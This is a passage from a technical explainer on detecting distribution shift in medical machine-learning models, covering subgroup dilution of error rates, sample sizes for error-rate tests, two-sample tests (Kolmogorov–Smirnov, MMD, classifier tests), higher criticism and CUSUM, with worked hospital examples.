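If a hospital has 5% of the patients and its own data shifts by a distance of 0.4, the pooled data shifts by 0.02. In a composition shift, a subgroup's share of the data changes from π to π′, and the pooled data shifts by |π′ − π| times the distance between the subgroup and the rest. Even a large change in share therefore barely changes the pooled data if the subgroup and the rest have similar data.

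Risk is an average over cases, so it follows the same pattern. After a within-subgroup shift, the overall error rises by π times the subgroup's rise. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of cases everywhere, and a fault then raises the error to 30% in a subgroup with 5% of the cases. The overall error becomes

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 11%.

The table shows this for 10,000 patients. In the last column, a software update at the other hospitals happens to prevent 100 errors there in the same month.

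| Errors among | Before | Fault in the subgroup | Fault, with a gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 patients in the subgroup | 50 (10%) | 150 (30%) | 150 (30%) |
| 9,500 other patients | 950 (10%) | 950 (10%) | 850 (8.9%) |
| All 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,100 (11%) | 1,000 (10%) |

When an improvement elsewhere cancels out the subgroup's 20-point rise in error, the overall error does not change, so no amount of data on it would reveal the fault. Even without that improvement, no fault in this subgroup could breach a 5-point tolerance on the overall error, since getting every patient in it wrong would add only 4.5 points. Tracking the subgroup separately shows the full 20-point rise but uses only one case in twenty, which affects how long detection takes.

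When a composition shift changes a subgroup's share of the data from π to π′, the overall error changes by (π′ − π) times the difference between the subgroup's error rate and that of the rest. If both have an error rate of 10%, changing the mix doesn't affect the overall error. The two kinds of shift can also compound. If the faulty hospital doubles its share to 10%, the overall error rises to 12%.

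For any number of subgroups, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove that a composition shift changes the risk by

R(Q) − R(P) = TV(shares) × (R_max − R_min) × A.

TV(shares) is the total variation distance between the old and new subgroup shares, and R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest subgroup risks. A ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when cases move towards subgroups with higher error rates. Suppose three hospitals have error rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. If the middle hospital's share of cases falls by 20 percentage points and the other two shares rise by 10 each, A is zero and the average error rate stays the same.

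Uneven losses of this sort occur with real data. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions, moving it from an academic hospital to one that serves a different population. Average accuracy fell by 6.1 points, but it fell by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new patients. Since 0.42 × 15.4 is about 6.5, that subgroup could account for the whole decline, assuming its share was similar at both hospitals. The investigation led them to one variable, the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. After they corrected this, the test no longer found any subgroup in which changes in the inputs caused a significant drop in accuracy.

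Singh and colleagues also explain why common distance measures give small subgroups so little weight. Maximum mean discrepancy, often used in two-sample tests, is based on the function whose average differs most between the old and new data. A function that picks out one subgroup's errors is zero for everyone else, so its average over all cases shrinks with the subgroup's share. Their test averages only over the subgroup's members. It needs labels, and the user must set a minimum subgroup size and a minimum loss of accuracy to avoid alarms over trivial declines.

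### Why looking for odd cases misses a change in the mix

Out-of-distribution detection, a common safeguard, checks each case separately and flags those that look unlike the source data. It can catch a photograph of a foot submitted by mistake, but it is poorly suited to detecting composition shifts, which change how often each kind of case appears without introducing unfamiliar ones.

The algebra shows how little such a detector can respond. Let F be the set of images it flags. Under a composition shift, the share of flagged images becomes

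Q(F) = P(F) + (π′ − π)(P_group(F) − P_rest(F)).

If the detector rates members of the subgroup as no more unusual than other cases, the last bracket is zero and the detector flags as many images as before, no matter how much the subgroup grows.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) used handwritten digits to test ODIN, a detector that relies on a classifier's confidence in its own answer. They set the threshold so that ODIN flagged 5% of source images. When the classifier had been trained without any 5s, ODIN flagged 80% of the 5s. They then trained a classifier on all ten digits and gave it only 5s, an extreme composition shift. ODIN flagged 4% of them, slightly below the rate for source images. Other detectors and other shifts gave similar results.

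A monitor for composition shifts must compare whole sets of cases. It can still use an outlier score if it tests for a change in the distribution of scores rather than for a single extreme value. Shifts within a subgroup may or may not trigger an outlier detector. A faulty camera that tints every image green probably would, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that subtler changes in how images are taken can harm a model without triggering distance-based alarms.

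### Four types of composition shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, examine composition shifts from the side of training. They keep the distribution within each group fixed and let only the shares change. They also assume that an input x consists of core features, which indicate the outcome reliably, and attributes a, such as the camera or the patient's sex, which do not. Bayes' rule then gives

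P(y|x) = [P(core|y) / P(core)] × [P(a|y, core) / P(a|core)] × P(y).

The first factor is the same in the source and the target. A model can make errors because of the second factor if it learns a misleading link between attribute and outcome, or because of the third if it learns class frequencies that no longer hold. This leads to four basic types of subgroup shift, which can occur together.

| Type | Problem in the training data | Eye-screening example | Measure of degree |
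|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with the outcome, but will not in use | Camera A took most of the diseased eyes | Normalised mutual information between attribute and outcome |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute value is much rarer than another | Few photographs come from camera B | Normalised entropy of the attribute |
| Class imbalance | One outcome is much rarer than another | Few eyes need a specialist | Normalised entropy of the outcome |
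| Attribute generalisation | An attribute value is missing altogether | No photographs come from camera C | Present or absent |

Entropy, H, measures how evenly a variable is spread over its values. Yang and colleagues divide it by its maximum, so 1 means perfect balance. Mutual information, I(A; Y), measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the outcome. They normalise it as 2I(A; Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)), which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). In the earlier example, where camera A took 80% of the diseased eyes and 20% of the healthy ones, the normalised mutual information is 0.22, and the normalised entropy is 0.90 for the camera and 0.72 for the outcome.

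Mutual information and entropy each describe a single dataset. A developer can use them to see how lopsided the training data are, and so which composition shifts might hurt performance, but they don't measure how far the data in use have shifted. Attribute generalisation is also the only one of the four types in which individual cases can look new, as the 5s did to the classifier trained without any.

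Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They mainly measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model performs worst. In the hardest setting, where attributes were unknown during both training and model selection, the specialised algorithms consistently beat ordinary training under spurious correlation and class imbalance. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with both class and attribute imbalance, the best method raised worst-group accuracy from 42% to 76%. The algorithms gained little under attribute imbalance. On MIMIC-CXR, another set of chest X-rays, ordinary training reached 68.6% and the best alternative 68.7%. Under attribute generalisation, the algorithms tended to do worse than ordinary training.

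The metric used to decide when to stop training mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm. Yang and colleagues compared stopping rules on six of the datasets. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15 points lower, on average, than the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest accuracy for the worst class narrowed that gap to 1.8 points and required no knowledge of the groups. They also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, so a screening model that improves for its worst-served group may send more healthy people to a specialist.

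### What later work changed

The most serious gap in this framework is its assumption that each group looks the same in training and in use. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. One of their datasets was CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the model must tell whether a person has blond hair. Blond men make up about 1% of the training images. In the altered version, the blond men in training wore no glasses and those in the test all did. This change lowered worst-group accuracy from 89% to 60% for Group DRO, a well-known method that trains a model to do well on its worst group, and from 90% to 72% for Jo and colleagues' own method, which also guards against changes within groups.

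Average accuracy under Group DRO barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.4%. The dilution formula predicts such a small change, since a fall of 29.5 points in 0.9% of cases lowers the average by about 0.3 points.

Label errors can distort such comparisons, as the results on bird photographs show. Group DRO's score seemed to rise after the shift, from 90.6% to 91.7%, because the original data labelled three species of landbird as waterbirds. With the labels corrected, the unshifted score was 94.1%, so the shift had lowered performance.

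The amount of protection each group needs is usually unknown, so Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, learn it from held-out data instead of setting it by hand. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) examines what mix of subgroups the training data should contain, without changing the algorithm. Subgroup shifts can still hurt newer models. Kim and colleagues tested TabPFN-3, a large pretrained model for tabular data, in a simulation with four groups. When two groups supplied 90% of the training data, accuracy averaged about 66% across the four groups but was only about 31% in the worst group.

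*ODP-Bench* (2025) may contain the most important later finding for monitoring. It compares methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels. These methods fail on datasets where the subgroups involve a strong spurious correlation. They do much better when the subgroups are simply categories of object, so the correlation seems to cause the failures. A hospital that relied on such methods could therefore get wrong accuracy estimates after a shift in which its model's shortcuts stop working.

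### Subgroups that nobody recorded

Tracking each subgroup separately works only if someone has recorded which cases belong to it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes "hidden stratification", in which data contain unrecognised subsets that affect a model's performance. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different, and a model may do badly on one while its overall score stays high.

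Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. In the test data, 80% of the positive cases already had a drain. The model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model had apparently learned to recognise the drain, and it performed worse on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger.

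A hidden subgroup can also cause performance to drop unexpectedly after an ordinary change in the mix of patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture model that detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which made up 6% of all fractures, so it must have detected about 98.6% of the rest. If a hospital used it mainly for patients whose fractures are hard to see, and half the fractures were subtle, the model would detect 94.3% overall. The share of missed fractures would triple, from 1.9% to 5.7%, with no change in the model or in either type of fracture.

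Researchers have proposed three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can list the relevant subclasses in advance and label the test data accordingly, but this misses any subclass they do not think of. A radiologist can look for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the chest drains were found, though this may miss rare subclasses. A clustering algorithm can also group cases by the model's internal features, so that people can inspect the clusters with the most errors. Among the pneumothorax cases, drains appeared in 17% of a high-error cluster and 84% of a low-error one. On X-rays of arms and legs, clustering barely separated the subclasses.

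Clustering can miss a failing subgroup. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out that training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant traits such as scanner settings, so its internal features may no longer contain the trait that defines the subgroup. Better record-keeping helps only in part, since *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always follow the categories that hospitals record. Koch and colleagues therefore compare the images directly, without a list of subgroups. Such a test can detect that the mix of images has changed, but it does not identify which patients are affected or show whether the model does worse on them.

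## Theory: how the size of a shift sets the sample a test needs

The smaller the shift, the more cases a test needs to detect it. For an error rate, this number is simple to calculate because each checked case is either right or wrong.

### Detecting a rise in an error rate

Suppose a model's error rate was p₀ at validation and a hospital wants to detect a rise to p₁. Specialists check n new cases and count the model's errors. If the true error rate is p, the observed rate varies around p across samples with a standard deviation of √(pq/n), where q = 1 − p. In large samples, the observed rate is approximately normally distributed.

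The hospital raises an alarm if the observed rate is above some line. To keep the false-alarm rate at α, it puts the line at

p₀ + z_α√(p₀q₀/n),

where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (1.645 for α = 0.05). To have power 1 − β, the line must also lie z_β standard deviations below the new error rate, at

p₁ − z_β√(p₁q₁/n),

where z_β is 0.842 for a power of 80%. Setting the two expressions equal and writing δ for the rise p₁ − p₀ gives

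n ≈ (z_α√(p₀q₀) + z_β√(p₁q₁))² / δ².

*Sample sizes required*, a page in the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, gives the same formula with a factory example. If 10% of products are defective, a manager who wants a 90% chance of noticing a rise to 20% has to inspect 102 items.

Halving the rise roughly quadruples the required sample, because the formula divides by the square of the rise. At 80% power, detecting a rise from 10% to 11% takes about 5,700 cases, and detecting a rise from 10% to 10.5% takes about 22,600. The formula treats p₀ as known exactly. If p₀ comes from a validation sample no larger than the new one, its random error adds uncertainty to the comparison, and n roughly doubles.

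### Watching everybody or watching the subgroup

The fault in the earlier example raises the error from 10% to 30% in a subgroup with 5% of the cases. This raises the overall error only to 11%, so a hospital that monitors the overall rate needs about 5,700 checked cases to detect the fault. If it monitors the subgroup alone, δ is 0.20 instead of 0.01, and the formula gives a sample of 20 cases. The hospital would see about 400 patients in the time it takes to collect those 20.

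The Indian screening programme had about 400 images graded per quarter. At that pace, detecting the fault from the overall rate would take three and a half years, while one quarter's images would include about 20 from the subgroup. A hospital that knows which subgroup to watch can also send only that subgroup's images to the specialists, so it pays for 20 grades instead of 400, though it still has to wait for 400 patients.

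If the error rate rises by Δ in a subgroup with share π, the overall rate rises by πΔ. Because the formula divides by δ², the number of cases needed to detect the overall rise grows as 1/(πΔ)². The subgroup's own rate rises by the full Δ, so the number of subgroup cases needed to detect that rise does not depend on π. Collecting them takes that number divided by π in total cases. The total therefore grows as 1/π² for a test of the overall rate and as 1/π for a test of the subgroup's rate. The table gives the formula's values for the same rise from 10% to 30%, before rounding up to whole subgroup cases.

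| Subgroup's share | Overall rate | One known subgroup | All subgroups of that size, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 386 | 97 | 147 |
| 5% | 5,727 | 386 | 754 |
| 1% | 139,940 | 1,932 | 4,712 |

When a shift affects everyone, however, monitoring the overall error rate detects it sooner than monitoring a subgroup. If the error rises from 10% to 11% for all patients, detecting the change in the overall rate still takes 5,700 cases. Detecting it in a subgroup with 5% of the patients takes 5,700 cases from that subgroup, or about 115,000 patients in total. A hospital that doesn't know what kind of fault to expect has reason to monitor both the overall rate and the subgroup rate.

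### The price of watching many subgroups

The last column of the table applies when the hospital doesn't know which subgroup will fail. With 20 subgroups of 5% each, it runs 20 tests, and at α = 0.05 the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% if the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so each test runs at 0.0025 and the chance of any false alarm stays at or below 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. This raises z_α from 1.645 to 2.807 and the number of cases required from the subgroup from 20 to 38. The total rises to about 750, still less than a seventh of what a test of the overall rate requires.

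Correcting for multiple tests increases the required sample slowly because the tails of the normal curve fall off so fast. With m tests, the square of the critical value is roughly 2 ln(m/α), so the sample grows with the logarithm of m. Witte, Elston and Cardon (2000), in *On the Relative Sample Size Required for Multiple Comparisons*, calculated how much larger a sample must be to keep 80% power in one-sided tests. Ten tests need 1.9 times the sample of a single test, 100 tests need 2.8 times and 100,000 tests need 5.6 times. The proportional increase is largest for the first few tests. Lazzeroni and Ray (2010), in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests on power, effect size*, found that with two-sided tests, going from one test to ten takes 70% more data, but going from one million to ten million takes only 13% more.

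These multipliers hold when the effect is equally large in every comparison. In genetics, the field both papers address, adding tests doesn't reduce the data for each one, because every patient supplies all the genes. But dividing patients into more subgroups leaves fewer patients in each. In the table, going from 20 subgroups to 100 raises the total sample needed about sixfold, with a factor of five from the smaller shares and only 1.25 from the stricter correction.

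### Exact figures for small samples

Twenty cases are too few for the normal approximation. NIST suggests using it only if np₀ is at least 5, which at a 10% error rate means at least 50 cases. The binomial distribution gives exact figures.

If the hospital checks 20 subgroup cases and raises an alarm at five or more errors, the false-alarm rate is 4.3% and the power is 76%, slightly short of the target. Lowering the threshold to four errors would increase the power but raise the false-alarm rate to 13%, and there is no threshold in between because errors come in whole numbers. The smallest sample that meets both targets is 25 cases with an alarm at six errors, which gives a power of 81%. With the correction for 20 subgroups, the smallest sample is 48 cases with an alarm at 12 errors, compared with the formula's 38 cases. The total number of patients needed therefore rises from 400 to 500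 without the correction and from 750 to 960 with it.

The formula also gives too small a sample for some clinical trials. *FRACTION*, a trial of a drug combination for a bone marrow disease, was designed to distinguish a response rate of 20% from one of 5%, with the same α and power. The formula gives 22 patients, but the exact design in the trial's protocol needs 27. A handbook correction that adds 1/δ to the sample raises the hospital's first figure from 20 to the correct 25, but its second only from 38 to 43. Witte and colleagues warn that the normal approximation is less accurate far out in the tails, where a strict correction puts the alarm line.

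### Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's outputs

All these figures assume that somebody has labelled the cases. Without labels, a monitor can only compare the new photographs with the old ones, and a photograph has far too many pixels to compare one by one. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, studied ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before testing. One of them uses the outputs of the model itself:

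1. Run the model on n old and n new photographs, and record the probability it gives to each grade.
2. For each grade, work out the share of old photographs whose probability is at most z, and the same share for the new ones. Do this for every z.
3. Find the largest gap D between the two shares.
4. Turn each gap into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below α divided by the number of grades.

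Steps 2 and 3 make up the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its power depends on the true D, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the old and new outputs. In large samples, with n photographs on each side, an observed gap is significant at level α if it exceeds √(ln(2/α)/n). Because "the output is at most z" is an event, the true D cannot exceed the total variation between the old and new photographs. If one hospital supplies 5% of the photographs and its camera breaks, D is therefore at most 0.05. With five grades, each test uses α = 0.01, so a gap of 0.05 becomes significant only with about 2,100 photographs on each side, and good power requires more. Since D shrinks in proportion to π, the required sample again grows as 1/π².

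This test cannot detect a shift, however large, that leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts are trivial to construct but suspect they are rare when nobody is trying to fool the monitor. The pneumonia model whose outputs hardly changed with the mix of men and women is one natural example. The test also treats each grade separately, so it misses changes in how the probabilities for different grades vary together.

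At least for a single output, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is zero only if the old and new distributions are identical. Simpler tests lack this property. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) compared a normal distribution with a more sharply peaked one that had the same mean and variance. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which compares average ranks, did worst of the tests they tried because the average ranks were equal.

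### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare the photographs directly. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the largest difference between a function's mean under P and its mean under Q, over all functions in a chosen class. Total variation has a similar definition but allows every bounded function, including ones jagged enough to fit the noise in a sample, while MMD allows only smooth ones. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (2008), an early version of the paper, explains that the class must be rich enough that MMD is zero only when P = Q, but small enough that estimates converge quickly as the sample grows.

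In practice, nobody has to search for the best function. The class comes from a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two photographs are. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²),

which is 1 for identical photographs and close to 0 for very different ones. The bandwidth γ sets how far apart two photographs can be and still count as similar. The squared discrepancy is then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

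where x and x′ are old photographs, and y and y′ new ones. It is positive if photographs resemble others from their own period more than they resemble those from the other period. To find out if the value is too large for chance, the analyst shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times, recomputes the value each time, and raises an alarm if the real one exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

The test's power depends on how large MMD² is relative to the noise in its estimate. When nothing has changed, this noise shrinks as 1/n, so the sample needed grows as 1/MMD². If only one subgroup shifts, the overall MMD is π times the MMD within that subgroup, as with total variation, so the sample needed again grows as 1/π².

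MMD can miss a large shift when the kernel measures the wrong kind of similarity. Suppose a flawed camera adds a few red specks to every photograph of a healthy eye. The specks may change the model's diagnosis, but they alter only a handful of pixels, so the distances between whole photographs stay almost the same and MMD² stays close to zero. MMD can also miss a shift if the bandwidth γ is so small that no two photographs count as similar, or so large that all of them do. Analysts usually set γ to the median distance between photographs in the pooled sample, which is called the median heuristic.

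### Classifier two-sample tests

A third approach is to train a second model to tell old photographs from new ones. If it can do so on photographs that it has not seen before, the two sets differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the procedure in five steps:

1. Label the old photographs 0 and the same number of new ones 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
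4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Raise an alarm if the accuracy is higher than guessing would plausibly produce.

If nothing has changed, the accuracy should be close to 50%. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + a. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the power, and solving it for the number of test photographs gives

n ≈ (½z_α + z_β√(¼ − a²))² / a².

This is the error-rate formula again, with p₀ = ½ and p₁ = ½ + a. The relevant distance is total variation, because the best possible classifier has an accuracy of ½ + ½TV(P, Q). If a hospital supplies 5% of the photographs and a new camera makes them look completely different, the total variation is 0.05. Even the best possible classifier is then right only 52.5% of the time, because it does no better than chance on the unchanged 95%. Detecting this shift takes about 2,500 test photographs, old and new combined, in addition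 to those used for training. If the hospital supplies only 1%, it takes about 62,000.

The test misses a shift if the classifier fails to learn it. If 5% of new photographs come from one hospital, a set of 500 new training photographs contains only about 25 from that hospital, which may be too few for the classifier to learn a subtle difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe a trade-off in which a flexible classifier can find more complicated differences but needs more training data, which leaves fewer photographs for the test.

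Accuracy also discards some of what the classifier has learned. In the example with the new camera, the classifier could be certain about the photographs that changed, but accuracy counts each of those correct answers the same as a lucky guess about an unchanged photograph. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) adds that accuracy can take only a limited number of values. With 20 test photographs, the probability of getting at least 14 right by chance is 5.8%, and the probability of getting at least 15 right is 2.1%. A test at the 5% level therefore has to require 15 correct answers, which reduces its power.

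In their work on subgroup shifts, Koch and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the classifier's average raw score on old and new photographs, so confident answers count for more. The loss from using accuracy can be modest. For normally distributed data whose mean has shifted, *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) proves that a test based on the accuracy of a simple linear classifier needs only a constant factor more data than the best possible test. The theorem assumes a known covariance.

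None of the three tests can detect a pure concept shift, however large.

### Why power falls in high dimensions

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that two mistakes gave kernel tests their reputation for working well on data with many dimensions.

How well a test seems to handle high dimensions depends on what researchers hold constant as they add dimensions. Suppose P is a cloud of points centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and Q is the same cloud moved to a new centre. If the new centre is (1, 1, 1, …), each added dimension provides more evidence of the shift, so the problem gets easier and a test can seem unaffected by high dimensions. Some well-known simulations were set up this way. Reddi and colleagues propose that a fair comparison keep the Kullback–Leibler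 divergence constant, because it governs how hard two distributions are to tell apart. A new centre of (1, 0, 0, …) does this, since the added dimensions contain only noise and the divergence stays at ½.

The other mistake is to confuse estimating MMD with testing if it is zero. The error of the estimate has a bound that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions d, which sounds reassuring. But the quantity itself shrinks. For the cloud moved by one unit, with γ set by the median heuristic, Reddi and colleagues find

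MMD² ≈ 1 / (e(d + 2)), where e ≈ 2.718.

MMD² falls from about 0.0036 in 100 dimensions to 0.000037 in 10,000, although the distributions are as different as before. In simulations, the test's power fell with dimension at every bandwidth tried. The median heuristic was the best way to choose the bandwidth for normal distributions. For Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, it made MMD² shrink exponentially with dimension, and larger bandwidths did better.

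The noise in the estimate also shrinks as dimensions are added, though more slowly, so the required sample grows roughly as √d rather than d. A simpler test, which adds up the squared differences in mean over all axes, scales the same way. With one-sided α = 0.05 and 80% power, it needs about 80 points per sample in 100 dimensions and about 700 in 10,000. If the analyst knows which axis the cloud moved along and compares the means on that axis alone, 13 points per sample are enough at the same significance level and power.

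A learned kernel or classifier is trained on part of the data to find the axis along which the data changed. Koch and colleagues use a neural network that turns each photograph into 128 numbers. They train it to make the MMD between old and new training photographs as large as possible, then run the test on photographs kept aside. If the training succeeds, the test depends mainly on features that changed, and recovers much of the power lost to irrelevant dimensions. But both methods need some of the new photographs for training. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the outputs of the existing model need no training, so they can use every new photograph in the test. They do better than a learned kernel if the shift strongly affects the model's outputs, and worse if it doesn't.

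No method is best for every shift. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) compares MMD with tests that use a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. For normal data in 200 dimensions, with a shift spread over many of them, MMD detected the shift 94% of the time and the random-forest test 63%. For Cauchy data, which contain occasional enormous values, MMD detected it 4% of the time and the random-forest test 95%. The enormous values probably dominate the distances between points that MMD relies on, so the shift hardly changes those distances. Decision trees only compare values with thresholds, so extreme values affect them little. On the normal data, using the forest's accuracy instead of its estimated probabilities lowered the detection rate from 63% to 51%.

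Related tests have similar weaknesses. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) reports that a well-known distance-based test for dependence between two sets of variables has only trivial power in high dimensions if the dependence is nonlinear and the individual variables are uncorrelated.

### Rare and weak effects

Sometimes a shift affects only a few cases and nobody knows which. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, work out when such a shift can still be detected. In one of their examples, a biological attack slightly raises the rate of some symptom in a few places within a region, and the authorities want to know before any single place looks alarming. A manufacturer whose model runs in thousands of clinics has much the same problem if a faulty update reaches only some of them.

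Give each of N clinics a score that follows a standard normal distribution as long as nothing has changed. After the change, a fraction π of the clinics have scores with mean μ instead of 0. If π is well above 1/√N, the average of all the scores moves by more than its random error, provided that μ isn't tiny. This is the 1/π² rule in another form, since π > 1/√N means N > 1/π². Donoho and Jin study smaller fractions, which they write as

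π = N^(−b), with b between ½ and 1,

and effects of size

μ = √(2r ln N), with r between 0 and 1.

With r below 1, a typical affected score is smaller than the largest score that chance alone produces among N clinics. So neither the average nor the top score is an obvious place to look. Detection is nevertheless possible if r exceeds the detection boundary:

- b − ½, for b between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1 − b))², for b between ¾ and 1.

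Above the boundary, the best test's chances of a false alarm and of a miss both tend to zero as N grows. Below it, the two chances add up to 1 in the limit for every test, so no test does better in the limit than raising alarms at random.

The best test in this sense is a likelihood ratio test, which requires knowing π and μ in advance. Donoho and Jin show that a method called higher criticism succeeds in the same region without knowing either. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young psychologist pleased to have 11 significant results out of 250 tests at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels t and keeps the largest discrepancy:

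HC = max over t of √N × (share of p-values below t − t) / √(t(1 − t)).

In one of their simulations, 1,000 of a million scores have a mean of 2.04 instead of 0. This moves the overall average by 2.0 standard errors, which a 5% test detects about 65% of the time. A Bonferroni test, which looks for any single score above 5.33, succeeds about 42% of the time. The evidence is stronger in the number of scores above 4.07, twice the size of the effect. Chance puts about 23 there and the affected cases add about 21, an excess of 4.3 standard deviations. Scores near 2.04 are much weaker evidence because tens of thousands of unaffected cases score that high. Higher criticism can be used without knowing the best cut-off in advance, but because it has to search for one, it needs a larger excess to raise an alarm than a test with a preset cut-off.

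The table shows the boundary for a million scores. The last column gives the effect that a test needs if it uses only the largest score.

| Affected scores | Effect needed by the best test | Effect needed by the largest score |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | 1.66 | 1.93 |
| 32 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 3.59 | 3.59 |

When very few scores are affected, a Bonferroni test does as well as any. Higher criticism does better when more scores are affected but each shifts less.

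The boundary describes the limit of infinite N, and real samples can be far from that limit. Donoho and Jin calculate an example above the boundary, with b = ½ and r = 0.05. Even with ten billion scores, the expected excess at the best cut-off is smaller than the value HC typically reaches by chance. A single tiny p-value can also make HC very large, so they recommend leaving out p-values below 1/N. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) notes that the rival Berk–Jones statistic has the same boundary and seems to do better in finite samples.

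Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, extend the boundary beyond normal scores to a wide range of distributions and show that higher criticism remains optimal under mild conditions. These results are for a single score per case. With several measurements per case, *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) describes it as unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to work equally well.

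A hospital could apply higher criticism to single photographs by giving each an outlier score and converting the scores to p-values using the old photographs. It might then notice a broken camera long before the average score moved, if the affected photographs look strange enough.

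## Theory: how the size of a shift sets the delay before an alarm

The right sample size for a test on a fixed batch depends on the size of the shift, which nobody knows in advance. A running monitor avoids this problem by updating its evidence with every case and raising an alarm once the evidence is strong enough, which happens sooner for larger shifts.

### CUSUM

The classic running monitor is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It assumes that the analyst knows both P and Q. Suppose each photograph gets a single score x, such as a measure of blur. The score follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, until a camera fault raises the mean to μ. CUSUM then works as follows:

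1. Start a running total S at 0.
2. For each new photograph, calculate the log-likelihood ratio ln(Q(x)/P(x)), which is positive if the score is more probable after the fault than before it. For the normal score it equals μx − μ²/2.
3. Add this number to S. If the result is negative, set S back to 0.
4. Raise an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

If μ is 1, each photograph adds x − 0.5 to the total. Scores of 0.3, −1.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 2.1 give totals of 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.9. Without the reset in step 3, a year of ordinary photographs would push the total far below zero, and after a fault it would have to climb back to zero before it could rise enough to cause an alarm.

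### The delay law

After the fault, S rises by an average of KL(Q ‖ P) per case, because the divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio. A threshold of h = ln(ARL) is enough to guarantee the chosen average run length. Dividing the height by the speed gives

delay ≈ ln(ARL) / KL(Q ‖ P).

*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives this as a first-order result, which becomes accurate as the run length goes to infinity. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) showed that no monitor has a shorter delay in this limit.

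Lorden's measure of delay assumes the worst data before the shift as well as the worst starting time. For CUSUM, the worst case is that S is 0 when the shift begins. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay at any run length, however short. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) restates this result.

For the normal score, the divergence is μ²/2. The table uses a run length of 10,000, whose logarithm is 9.21.

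| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Divergence per case | Delay by the law | Closer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,840 | 600 |

The last column comes from a finer approximation, which treats S as a continuous random walk. With D for the divergence and y for a number slightly above the threshold h,

ARL ≈ (e^y − y − 1)/D and delay ≈ (y − 1 + e^(−y))/D.

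For the smallest shift, the threshold y is 4.0, far below 9.21. Each photograph adds so little evidence that S takes thousands of cases to reach even 4 by chance, so this lower threshold still gives a run length of 10,000. The law is a good guide for large shifts but overestimates the delay for small ones.

### When only a few cases shift

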